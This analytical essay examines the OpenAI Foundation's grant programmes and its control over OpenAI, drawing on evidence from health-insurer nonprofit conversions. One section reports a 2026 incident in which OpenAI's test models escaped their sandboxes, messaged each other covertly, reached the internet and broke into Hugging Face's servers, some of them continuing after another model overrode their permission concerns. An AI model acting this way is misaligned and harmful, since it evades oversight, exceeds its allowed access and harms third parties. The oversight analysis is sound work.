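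Dropping "safely" may not change the purpose much, since an AI that caused a disaster would not benefit humanity, but an attorney general could have enforced an explicit word more easily than an implied one. Dropping the phrase about financial return is more revealing, because the Foundation's wealth is now mostly in shares that pay off only if the company makes money.

The nonprofit's work has changed even more than the wording of its mission. It began as an AI research laboratory, and now it mainly gives grants and oversees the company that does the research. Taylor divides its work into helping people use AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the problems AI creates. Almost any cause could fit one of these headings, so the programmes have to be judged separately.

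Funding for AI model safety is the closest to the original purpose. The Foundation plans to pay for independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research into preventing failures or detecting them early. This work is part of a wider programme, AI resilience, that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on children. The biosecurity work includes natural outbreaks and ones that AI might help someone cause, but only the second kind is specific to an AI charity. Research on children is close to the mission, but also to the company's own obligations. The attorneys general had already pressed OpenAI about harmful conversations with teenagers, and the Foundation should not pay for safeguards that the company owes its customers anyway.

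The programme on jobs and the economy also has a good claim to serve the mission of benefiting all of humanity, because AI will not have done that if it makes a few companies rich while many people lose their work. In March 2026 the Foundation was consulting unions, small businesses and economists about what to fund. The programme's success will depend on whether it pays for help that displaced workers want or mostly for studies of them.

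The life sciences programme is further from OpenAI's purpose. The Foundation's first projects would use AI to study Alzheimer's disease, open up more health data to researchers and speed up work on neglected diseases that kill or disable many people. Any of these could do enormous good, but many other charities fund medical research, and the connection to OpenAI's purpose is that scientists would use AI to do it. By that reasoning, the Foundation could fund nearly any field in which AI is useful, just as The California Endowment can fund nearly anything that affects health. The programme has already changed its name once, from "Health & Curing Diseases" to "Life Sciences & Curing Diseases". Taylor says the new name reflects a focus on biology and medical research as the way to cure disease, which is reasonable, but basic biology is a wider field than medicine.

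A simple test is whether the Foundation would fund the best Alzheimer's proposal even if the project used a competitor's AI or no AI at all. If it would, the programme is ordinary medical philanthropy with a large budget, and the public may be glad of it. If the Foundation favoured projects that used OpenAI's products, it would be building a market for the company. How closely the $25 billion commitment follows the founding purpose will depend largely on how the Foundation divides the money between medicine and AI resilience.

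The same question applies to the community grants on a smaller scale. Taylor describes them as helping people understand AI, benefit from it and adapt to the changes it brings. A class that only taught laid-off workers to use ChatGPT would be hard to tell apart from marketing, while one that taught them to judge when a chatbot is wrong would serve the mission whatever chatbot they used.

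## What the foundations achieved and what the conversions cost

A foundation can keep to its purpose and still achieve little. Judging whether the health conversions benefited the public overall requires knowing what the grants changed and what happened to customers once shareholders owned their insurer. Foundations have published a great deal about their grants, but little of it separates the grants' effects from other causes of change. Economists have studied the effects on customers more rigorously, though their results seem to conflict.

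### What would count as evidence

The effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so evaluators estimate it from similar places or people that got no grant. Suppose health coverage rises from 80% to 90% in towns where a foundation paid for enrolment drives, and from 80% to 87% in similar towns where it did not. The drives then added about 3 percentage points, not 10:

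$$\text{effect} = (90 - 80) - (87 - 80) = 3$$

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is right only if coverage in both groups of towns would have changed by the same amount without the drives. The surest way to make the groups comparable is to pick the funded towns by lottery.

Foundations usually pick the neediest places or the strongest organisations, which might have changed differently from the rest even without the grants. When a foundation pays for a campaign to change state law, the new law applies in every town, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Most large programmes also have several funders, and each can claim the same success. The people an evaluator interviews may be hoping for another grant, and the foundation usually pays the evaluator.

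Many conversion foundations did little evaluation in their early years. In 2003 the consulting firm LECG noted a lack of systematic research on how well the Blue Cross foundations' grants worked, according to Managed Care's *Health plan foundations how well are they spending money*. The Missouri Foundation for Health hired its first full-time programme evaluator about seven years after it opened.

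### Building Healthy Communities

In 2010 The California Endowment began Building Healthy Communities, a ten-year programme in 14 places with poor health, including Boyle Heights in Los Angeles, parts of Fresno, and Del Norte County with its neighbouring tribal lands. *Toward Health and Racial Equity* (Farrow, Rogers and Henderson-Frakes, 2020), a review commissioned by the Endowment, reports that the foundation planned to spend $1 billion but spent $1.75 billion. That is an average of $12.5 million a year for each place, although some of the money paid for statewide campaigns.

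The Endowment started with ten outcomes it had chosen itself, but community groups objected that it should support their priorities instead. It then turned towards community organising, which accounted for about 77% of the spending over the decade.

Farrow and colleagues drew on earlier evaluations and interviews with 40 people, including the Endowment's board and staff, its partners and leaders of other foundations. They write that the programme's partners contributed to more than 1,250 local policy wins and other benefits. They also note that over four million more Californians had health coverage than in 2010, that changes in school policy had spared more than 400,000 young people suspension or expulsion, and that a million people had become eligible for release from prison or to have their offence reclassified as less serious.

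The coverage figure is poor evidence of the programme's effect. The federal Affordable Care Act funded a large expansion of public insurance in those years, and most of the four million would probably have gained coverage without the Endowment, although its campaigns may have enrolled some of them sooner. The Endowment also mentions a fall of more than 75% in youth arrests, but these were falling across the country. The halving of school suspensions is stronger evidence because the partners campaigned for that change. Even so, a proper test would have compared districts where they campaigned hard with similar districts where they did not. The number of policy wins is not very informative because it gives a small change in a city's rules the same weight as a new state law.

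The California Endowment's *2010-2020 BHC Dashboard* (2020) states that the review "does not and cannot attribute, prove, and/or quantify impact". A few paragraphs later it describes a "tremendous impact" on the communities and the state, which is hard to reconcile with that caveat.

*Evolution not Revolution* (Williams-Pulfer, 2023), a case study for people who work in philanthropy, explains why the Endowment lacked better evidence. Astrid Hendricks, its director of evaluation until 2010, thought the foundation's targets were "huge and unattainable", and too few board members wanted to invest in evaluation. She left just before the programme began, and the job was vacant for a year. Her successor, Jim Keddy, was an experienced community organiser with very little formal training in evaluation. He let each of the 14 communities shape its own evaluation, which suited them but made the results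 harder to combine.

Keddy said some board members were "pounding the table" and asking what they were getting for the money. They wanted to see changes in the health of whole populations, and he told them these would take longer. Three years into the programme, the Endowment paused to commission an outside assessment, FSG's *The California Endowment Strategic Review Executive Summary*, which mostly helped it adjust its strategy. In 2016, the programme's seventh year, the board approved a new set of goals centred on residents' power. Measures adopted that late cannot easily show what has changed since the first year.

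NCRP, a watchdog group for foundations, called the results of its assessment of the Endowment "overwhelmingly positive" and gave it an award in 2014. But NCRP used its standards for social justice philanthropy, which mostly concern how a foundation gives. By NCRP's figures, the Endowment gave away $144 million in 2012, a little under $4 per Californian, so even a very effective programme would have been hard to detect in statewide health statistics.

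### The Violence Prevention Initiative

The California Wellness Foundation was barely six months old when it launched a ten-year, $60 million campaign against youth violence in 1992, according to its *Shifting a Paradigm To Save Young Lives* (2011). The campaign treated violence as a public health problem and paid for research, fellowships, policy work and violence prevention projects by 18 community organisations. Berkeley Media Studies Group, which coached these organisations, describes their work in *Violence Prevention Initiative*.

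Greenwood, Wasserman and colleagues (2001), in *California Wellness Foundation's Violence Prevention Initiative*, evaluated the initiative's first five years with case studies, interviews and statistical methods. They concede that their judgements are subjective, because the foundation had never specified measurable objectives. They also think it was a mistake to look for community-wide changes so soon, and that more money should have gone into studying how the local projects influenced young people. In their view, the most important result was that participants had come to see themselves as part of a movement, and this was almost impossible to measure in the usual ways.

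The policy work left a clearer record, since anyone can check when a law was passed. About 110 communities passed more than 300 ordinances to limit the availability of guns or promote gun safety, and the legislature passed 24 statewide gun laws, according to *Successful public policy change in California* (2005). But other groups were also campaigning for gun control, and youth homicide fell sharply across the United States after 1993, including in states with no such programme. To credit the ordinances with reducing violence, an evaluator would need to show that it fell faster in the places that passed them than in similar places that did not.

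Some of the local projects failed. Thomas David, who had helped run the foundation, blamed haste when he told *Managed Care* about a coalition of nonprofits in Fresno that was badly equipped for the work and "faltered".

Both Californian programmes set out to improve health or reduce violence, but ended up valuing the networks they had built more than those goals. Networks may well be worth having, but a foundation that chooses its main achievement after seeing the results can almost always claim success.

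### A data exchange that closed

A grant's failure is sometimes easier to establish than its success. In 1999 the California HealthCare Foundation gave $10 million to a project in Santa Barbara County that would let doctors, hospitals and laboratories share patients' records electronically. The grant went to county officials and CareScience, whose chief executive, David Brailer, had proposed the system two years earlier. The backers hoped other places would copy it. The project disbanded in 2006, according to Health Imaging's *Failed Santa Barbara RHIO offers lessons learned*.

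The foundation deserves credit for publishing an independent evaluation by Miller and Miller (2007), in *The Santa Barbara County Care Data Exchange*. A journal article with the same title and year concludes that the participants saw no compelling value in the first services offered. Technical delays and worries about privacy and legal liability made matters worse. California Healthline's *Santa Barbara County Health Data Project Proves Instructive* reports that Sam Karp, a vice president of the foundation, also blamed flawed design and execution.

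People who knew the project well drew different lessons from it. Brailer and Karp thought that outright subsidies tend to undermine such systems, presumably because a hospital that pays nothing has little reason to insist that the system work. According to the journal article, similar exchanges may struggle without some mix of grants, incentives and legal mandates, because some of their services are useful to society but unprofitable. These views are compatible if a subsidy comes with a duty to use the system, but a foundation that provides the subsidy would need a government to impose that duty.

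The California Health Care Foundation has since described the case in two ways. *A Timeline of Health Data Exchange in California* (2021) reports the closure and the reasons for it. A history for the foundation's thirtieth anniversary lists the exchange under "pioneering" work and omits the closure.

In the same history, the California Health Care Foundation makes a claim about maternal deaths that is stronger because it includes a national comparison. The foundation was an early investor in a data centre that helped hospitals improve maternity care, and California's maternal mortality rate fell by 65% between 2006 and 2016 while the national rate rose. However, many hospitals and public agencies took part, and some of the national rise came from a change in how death certificates recorded pregnancy. The foundation probably contributed to a real improvement, but nobody can say how much of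 the 65% fall it caused.

All three foundations came from insurers or health plans. A hospital foundation with $50 million can spend perhaps $2.5 million a year, which leaves little for a rigorous evaluation.

None of these evaluations measures whether a state or town with a conversion foundation became healthier than a similar one without. A researcher could, for example, compare Virginia, where the insurer converted but the state kept the money, with states where a foundation received the proceeds. That would help separate the effect of the foundation from the effect of the conversion.

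### What happened to premiums

Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, compared the price of employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009 in places where the Blue Cross insurer converted and places where it did not. The conversions studied were in 11 states and covered 28 local insurance markets. The states include Missouri, New York and Ohio but not California, whose insurer had converted before the data begin.

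Premiums did not change significantly across all the converting markets, but the effect differed greatly between markets. An earlier version of the study, by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, is quoted in The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers*. It estimated that premiums rose roughly 13% in markets where Blue Cross had held more than a fifth of customers before it converted. Elsewhere the effect was close to zero. In the appendix to the 2019 article, which uses a wider group of states for comparison, Dafny estimates a rise of 18 points in the larger insurers' markets on a price index that averaged 190, or just under 10% of the average.

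The rise in those markets was gradual, reaching about 10 points one year after the conversion, 15 points after two years and 23 points from the third year on. Before the conversions, premiums there had not clearly been rising relative to other markets, which makes it less likely that the insurers converted where prices were about to rise anyway. The result also held when Dafny dropped each of the 11 states in turn.

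Rival insurers also raised their premiums, which fits the idea that a large nonprofit had held prices down across the market. A large nonprofit that aims to cover more people will charge less than it could, and its competitors have to stay close to its price. When it starts to maximise profit, they can all charge more. A small insurer has too little influence on its rivals' prices to have this effect, whether or not it is a nonprofit.

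Dafny found no sign in the plans that employees chose that better service justified the higher prices. Her estimates suggest slightly worse quality, but they are too imprecise to show a decline. The increases applied to fully insured plans, in which the insurer bears the cost of claims. Employers that paid their workers' claims themselves and hired an insurer only to administer the plan saw little or no change.

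### What happened to coverage

Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, found that conversions left fewer people uninsured. Consumer groups had predicted the opposite, and a rise in premiums should leave more people uninsured. Lieber used census surveys with about two million responses from people aged 22 to 64 to compare 16 states where a Blue Cross plan converted with the rest of the country between 1987 and 2008. Five years after a conversion, the share of people with any health insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than he would otherwise have expected. That is 9% fewer uninsured people, or about a million across the 16 states.

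Lieber's method allows for slow changes in coverage. States where insurers later converted had been losing private coverage relative to other states for years. Lieber assumes that this decline would have continued, and counts the break in the trend as part of the conversion's effect. If the decline would have stopped anyway, one of his main estimates for private insurance would fall from 2.4 percentage points to about 1.9, based on his rounded figures.

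He also looked at states where Blue Cross plans tried to convert and failed. Coverage did not improve in those states, though it should have if insurers had simply chosen to convert where coverage was about to improve. The disputes that stopped those conversions were often about executives' bonuses or the charity's share, which have no obvious connection with trends in coverage.

The people who gained coverage were mostly healthy. Private coverage rose by 2 percentage points among people without a disability that kept them from working and hardly at all among people in fair or poor health. Among workers in small firms, it rose by about 3 points in states that let insurers charge sicker groups more, but did not rise in states with community rating. Lieber infers that the converted insurers had become better at attracting customers who were cheap to cover. His estimates for sick people are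 too imprecise to show whether they lost insurance. A fall of 1.5 percentage points among disabled people, for example, would be consistent with his data.

### Why the studies differ

An earlier review, Hall and Conover (2003), found little sign that converted Blue Cross plans had raised premiums faster than medical costs or sharply changed which customers they accepted. The most visible change was that the insurers bargained harder with doctors and hospitals, who were the group hurt most by the conversions, according to The Milbank Quarterly. Hall and Conover thought the conversions had so far done no serious harm to affordability or access across whole states, but warned that a state could not safely predict its own future from this record.

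Hall and Conover wrote very early. By Lieber's dating, nine of the 16 successful conversions took effect in 2002 or 2003, and the largest price increases Dafny found came three or more years after a conversion. Hall and Conover also studied whole states, where the average can hide a price increase in one city. Dafny's average effect is close to zero, so her study agrees with theirs more than its headline result suggests.

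Dafny and Lieber measured different things in different groups. Dafny's prices come from large employers, which rarely drop health insurance when it becomes more expensive. The gains Lieber found were strongest among younger people and people with low incomes. A converted insurer could have charged large employers more in cities it dominated while offering cheaper policies to small firms with healthy workers. Both findings would then be true, but neither study tests this explanation directly.

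Dafny and Lieber do disagree about Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Dafny found that enrolment rose where the converting insurer had been large, which suggests that some families may have given up private insurance. Lieber found practically no change, perhaps because his sample leaves out children, who make up a large part of Medicaid's membership.

The two economists largely agree about risk selection, which is insurers' efforts to avoid people who are likely to be ill. After a conversion, rival insurers spent about 3 percentage points more of their premium income on medical care, which suggests that they had taken on sicker customers. PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?* reproduces a passage in which Dafny interprets this as a sign that for-profit insurers are more likely to deter people in poor health. The Affordable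 Care Act later outlawed much of this behaviour, so a conversion today might do less of this harm.

### A rough sum for Missouri

Missouri is a good state for comparing what the foundations achieved with what the conversions cost, because Dafny's study covers it and its foundation is large. The Missouri Foundation for Health had about $1.2 billion in assets around 2008. If it spent 5% of that each year, its annual grants and running costs came to about $60 million.

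Nobody has published an estimate of the premium effect for Missouri alone, so the sum has to run backwards: how many people would have to pay the higher premiums before the extra cost matched the grants? If *G* is the yearly spending on grants, *p* the yearly premium per person and *e* the proportional rise, the break-even number of people is

$$N = \frac{G}{p \times e}$$

The table assumes a premium of $4,000 per person, roughly what employer-sponsored insurance cost at the time. It counts the whole increase as a loss to the public and leaves out the foundation's running costs.

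| Rise in premiums | Extra cost per person per year | People at which the extra cost equals $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 | 1.5 million |
| 5% | $200 | 300,000 |
| 10% | $400 | 150,000 |
| 13% | $520 | about 115,000 |

A 13% rise in premiums would cancel out the foundation's spending if it applied to only 2% of Missouri's almost six million residents. If 500,000 people were in affected plans and premiums rose by 10%, the extra cost would be $200 million a year, more than three times the grants. But if Blue Cross had less than a fifth of the customers in most of the state's markets, the most likely effect on premiums is close to zero, and nearly all the grant money is a net gain.

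Several things could change the result. Some of the extra premium income paid for the care of sicker patients, so it was not all profit. If Lieber's average effect applied to Missouri's perhaps 3.4 million residents aged 22 to 64, about 48,000 more people would be insured, a large benefit that the table leaves out. The costs and benefits also fall on different people. Employers and their workers pay the premiums, while the foundation's spending included $11 million on vaccines for young women who had neither private insurance nor Medicaid. A dollar may do more good for those women than for an insured worker.

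Part of the endowment may also have come from expected premium increases. A company buying an insurer pays for the profits it expects to make, including any from raising prices. If WellPoint expected to charge Missourians more when it bought the insurer, some of the foundation's money came indirectly from the customers whom the grants were supposed to compensate.

Gary Mendoza, who negotiated the Blue Cross of California settlement, thinks foundations do more for the public than the nonprofit insurers could. He told Managed Care that a foundation has more freedom to fill gaps in care, because an insurer that does much charity puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. LECG thought the foundations would probably make up for any loss of coverage by paying for clinics and other direct care. A foundation can do things an insurer cannot, but a clinic grant does not lower anyone's premium, and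 health plan foundations gave away only about $450 million a year across 15 states and the District of Columbia.

A regulator can examine both the benefits and the harms of a sale before approving it. Kansas's insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to study how a conversion would affect consumers. Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) describes how Maryland's commissioner, Steven Larsen, went further and had consultants examine premiums, access to care and payments to doctors. WellPoint would not disclose some of its pricing and underwriting policies, which left gaps in the analysis. Larsen doubted that general health programmes would repair the access problems a sale might cause. Judging by the Missouri sum, a foundation may also be too small to repair them.

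### Grants and conduct at OpenAI

The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI Foundation. It committed $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026, a pace of $1.5 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. If the pursuit of profit reduced the value customers get from OpenAI's services by more than 3% of what they pay, their loss would exceed the grants. The company's effects on people other than its customers could be much larger. A single decision about whether to release a dangerous model might matter more than many years of grants for AI safety.

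The comparison with insurers is too pessimistic in some ways. Dafny found harm only where the converting insurer had a large share of a local market. People who dislike ChatGPT can switch to a competitor's model more easily than an employer could leave a city's dominant insurer. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring may also have changed the company's behaviour less than a full conversion would have, because it already had a for-profit arm and its Foundation kept formal control.

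The OpenAI Foundation could also easily become the main funder of independent AI safety research, whereas sixty million dollars is very little compared with what Missourians spend on health care. Even with that funding, researchers who find a flaw can only help if the company acts on it, much as the Santa Barbara exchange was useless until hospitals wanted to use it.

Some of the Foundation's work would be easier to evaluate than community organising. If a retraining course has more applicants than places, a lottery can decide who gets in, and researchers can later compare the earnings of those admitted and those turned away. Researchers can test a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models by having one team plant a flaw in a model and another use the method to look for it. Broad claims to have made society more resilient would raise all the problems that Building Healthy Communities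 did, especially if the Foundation chose its measures halfway through.

The restructuring's effect on OpenAI will be harder to establish. Lieber could compare 16 states that had a conversion with the rest of the country. OpenAI is a single company that sells almost everywhere, so it can be compared only with its own past and a few rivals, and all of these companies are changing quickly for other reasons.

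## Whether the foundation should keep control of the company

The health foundations mostly took the money and gave up the business, as the California HealthCare Foundation did with WellPoint, whereas the OpenAI Foundation kept both a large stake and formal control of the company.

### Why the health model may not suit an AI laboratory

Giving up an insurer did little damage to the charity's purpose. Blue Cross existed to make care affordable, and a foundation could pursue that aim by paying for clinics or helping people enrol in public insurance. Still, after the separation, premiums rose in markets where the converting insurer had been large, and the foundations had no votes to oppose the increases. But state regulators could watch the insurer, and nobody thought that one bad decision by its managers might harm people around the world.

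OpenAI's purpose concerned the technology itself. Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit lawyer, told Wiblin that OpenAI's charity mattered because it sat "in the middle of a corporation that is doing this work". Once separated, she said, it would become an ordinary corporate foundation without "the inside track". She pointed to the protections in the old structure, which capped investors' profits, bound the board to the charitable purpose and required most directors to have no equity. Founders who only wanted to fund good causes would have had little need for these protections.

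The opposite view has some basis in the founding certificate. By her account, the stated purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which a separate grant-maker could do. But the certificate also includes a promise that the resulting technology will benefit the public, and a grant-maker has little influence over that when a company it does not control builds the models most people use.

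In December 2024, OpenAI proposed something close to the health model, in which the company would run the business and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It dropped the plan in May 2025 in favor of keeping the nonprofit in control.

### The argument for keeping control

Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, opposed the restructuring but regards the control rights that survived it as the most valuable part of the deal. Without those rights, a foundation with $280 billion in assets could hire every AI safety researcher in the world, and OpenAI could still ignore their findings. The foundation also couldn't easily buy control back, because $280 billion would buy less than a quarter of the company at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion.

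Foundation control also keeps attorneys general involved, because they supervise charities and have much less authority over ordinary companies. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation left directors in place who were undermining the mission, or if its safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Under the December 2024 plan, they would have lost nearly all of that oversight.

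OpenAI now also defends the foundation's control of the company. Taylor called the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" and argued that it makes the mission and commercial success advance together. That argument is less reassuring when the two conflict, which is the only time the power to stop a release is needed.

The best argument against keeping control is that legal control may be worth little in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but after it did, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Chan Loui, who wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, conceded that outside investment had grown so large that it looked as if "the tail is wagging the dog".

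Control can also protect managers instead of the public. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights in February 2025, when Elon Musk was trying to buy OpenAI. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to choose its board shields them from big investors such as Microsoft without benefiting the public.

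### The argument for separation

A foundation that depends on a company's shares for its funding has a reason to want a higher share price. If halting an important release cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation's $280 billion stake would lose $14 billion, more than nine years of grants at its 2026 pace. A foundation that had already sold its shares would lose nothing. The warrant makes the problem worse because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold by 2040. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

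To address this, the company's charter bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions. But the Foundation is itself a shareholder, and it spends its money on the mission. A director could sincerely argue that releasing a model on time would serve humanity by paying for an Alzheimer's cure, and the rule excludes that argument less easily than it excludes greed.

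The Eyes on OpenAI coalition comes closest to arguing for separation. It wants the charity's board and money to be independent of the company, and its complaint about directors who sit on both boards is strongest for decisions that would cost the company money. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that the two bankers who joined both boards in July run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

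Giving up control would not by itself remove the financial motive, however. A foundation that gave up control but kept its shares would want the price to rise just as much, and it would have no power to make the company pursue anything else. To remove the motive it would have to sell the shares, which takes years, and afterwards no owner of the company would have a duty to the public. The objections to shared directors and concentrated wealth are strong, but the Foundation could replace the directors and sell ordinary shares while keeping its control rights, so they are better arguments against OpenAI's present arrangement than against control itself.

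### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The 2025 memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but its clause on removing them omits the word "sole". Not For Private Gain reads the company's certificate of incorporation as also allowing shareholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

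Investors cannot choose replacement directors, so they could not install their own board. But they could remove directors who seemed too willing to delay products, and the Foundation's next appointees would know why their predecessors were removed. The Foundation can act much faster because it needs only a vote of its own board, while investors have to organise a vote of all shareholders.

The nonprofit's new powers are narrower than its old ones. It used to manage the whole business and was to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Those rights now cover AGI too. The duty to put the mission ahead of profit now applies only to safety and security, not to lobbying, for example.

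OpenAI also still publishes its Charter, in which it promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. But this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company much more firmly.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee of the board in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from help with weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

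The public cannot check whether the committee's legal powers are that broad. OpenAI has not published the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines them, or the contract that is supposed to give the committee its right of approval. The attorney general, however, must receive the contract and any material amendments.

A lack of staff may be a bigger problem than the legal wording. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anybody worked full-time on the Foundation's oversight of the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. When lawyers in the Musk trial asked Bret Taylor whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". A committee can supervise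 without doing research, but it needs people who can judge the quality of the company's research.

### What a stock market listing could weaken

OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which rests on its Class N shares. The danger is that bankers or new investors will ask the Foundation to give up those shares, and most of the people who would decide also sit on the board of the company raising the money. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that both the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

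A listing would also make it easier for investors to remove directors. The memorandum lets the company authorise more Class B shares, and issue them to pay for acquisitions, without the Foundation's approval. If *s* is the Foundation's share of the votes, the proportion of the other votes that investors need to remove a director against its wishes is

$$q = \frac{2/3}{1-s}$$

This assumes that every share carries one vote and that the two-thirds threshold counts all of them.

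| Foundation's share of votes | Share of other votes needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22% | 85% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

With its 26% stake, the Foundation could block the removal of a director as long as a few loyal employees or indifferent funds didn't vote for removal. If it sold all its ordinary shares to protect its endowment, two thirds of the other investors could remove a director. Diversifying is therefore sensible financially but would weaken the Foundation's control, unless it first gets the shareholders' removal right taken out of the certificate.

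### Two delays and a missing record

The best evidence that the committee's powers are real is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, and few corporate safety bodies have anything similar. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

But the public does not know which models these were, how long the delays lasted, or whether they came before or after the restructuring. A three-day delay for missing paperwork would be very different from a three-month delay over a dangerous capability. The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

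### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was running its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. The models could download software packages through a shared internal service. In May they began leaving each other messages on that service, and by the end of the month they had also used it to reach the internet.

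An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know what it meant. On 27 June the responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's technical report. The models' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the models were online and exchanging messages again.

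The models were trying to pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and models stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online, and the next day the models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some refused to take part. Others raised concerns that they lacked permission, then carried on after another model told them to go ahead.

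OpenAI's models ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July, and staff made the connection the next day.

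OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The failure was therefore partly a gap in monitoring, which an overseer with its own technical staff might have caught by asking which tests nobody was monitoring.

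The power to halt releases was of little use here, because the main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, but it could have intervened only if someone had told it about the warning signs, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. OpenAI is clarifying under its new procedures who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear even inside the company.

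In late July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* places the repair work under its normal safety governance, but describes the committee's role in one general sentence and names no decision it took. OpenAI's shorter public account does not mention the committee. The company did pause some training of its newest models, quarantine the research model and keep its largest planned training run on hold until late August. These steps were expensive, but management took them itself after a public embarrassment, so they give little evidence about whether the Foundation could have forced it to slow down.

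The release of GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards raised the same doubt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level, and describes stronger protections. It also says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The overview does not say what the committee decided, although the committee exists to judge such releases. Paul Christiano joined the committee six days after the release.

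Directors' reliance on staff for information is another weak point. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, whom *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links to the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Whoever is right, part-time directors need employees who are willing to bring them bad news. Critics also say that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, shortly before the attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

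### Three other ways to divide money, votes and enforcement

Control is easier to think about as three separate things: who gets the money, who has the votes, and who can sue when the company breaks its promises. A Danish drug company, another AI laboratory and a hospital sale in North Carolina each combine them differently.

| Company | Money | Votes | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WellPoint | Foundation held stock, then sold it | Trustee cast most of the foundation's votes | State regulator and the Blue Cross association |
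| OpenAI | Foundation holds roughly a quarter | Foundation appoints directors; investors can remove some | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation holds about 28% | Foundation has about 77% | Danish foundation regulator |
| Anthropic | Trust has no endowment | Trust appoints a growing number of directors | Anthropic and long-standing shareholders |
| Mission Health | Foundation received cash | Buyer has all of them | Foundation and attorney general, with a monitor |

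### Novo Nordisk and Danish foundation ownership

The Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company that makes Ozempic. Its financial stake is about as large as the one OpenAI's Foundation started with, but it holds a class of shares that carry ten times the normal votes and that its statutes forbid it to sell. Its two purposes are to give the company a stable owner and to support science and humanitarian work.

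Foundations own many of Denmark's largest companies, so researchers can compare foundation-owned companies with others. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that they survive longer, borrow less and change managers less often. Earlier studies found them about as profitable as other companies. This is fairly good evidence that a charity can own a business without ruining it, although the foundations that succeeded may have started with better companies.

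Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann also compared foundation-owned companies with each other. Companies tended to perform better when their foundation kept more distance from the business, for instance by sharing fewer directors with it. This does not prove that distance improves performance, because companies that were already doing well may have found it easier to keep that distance. But the finding weakens the claim that an owner must share directors with its company to be effective.

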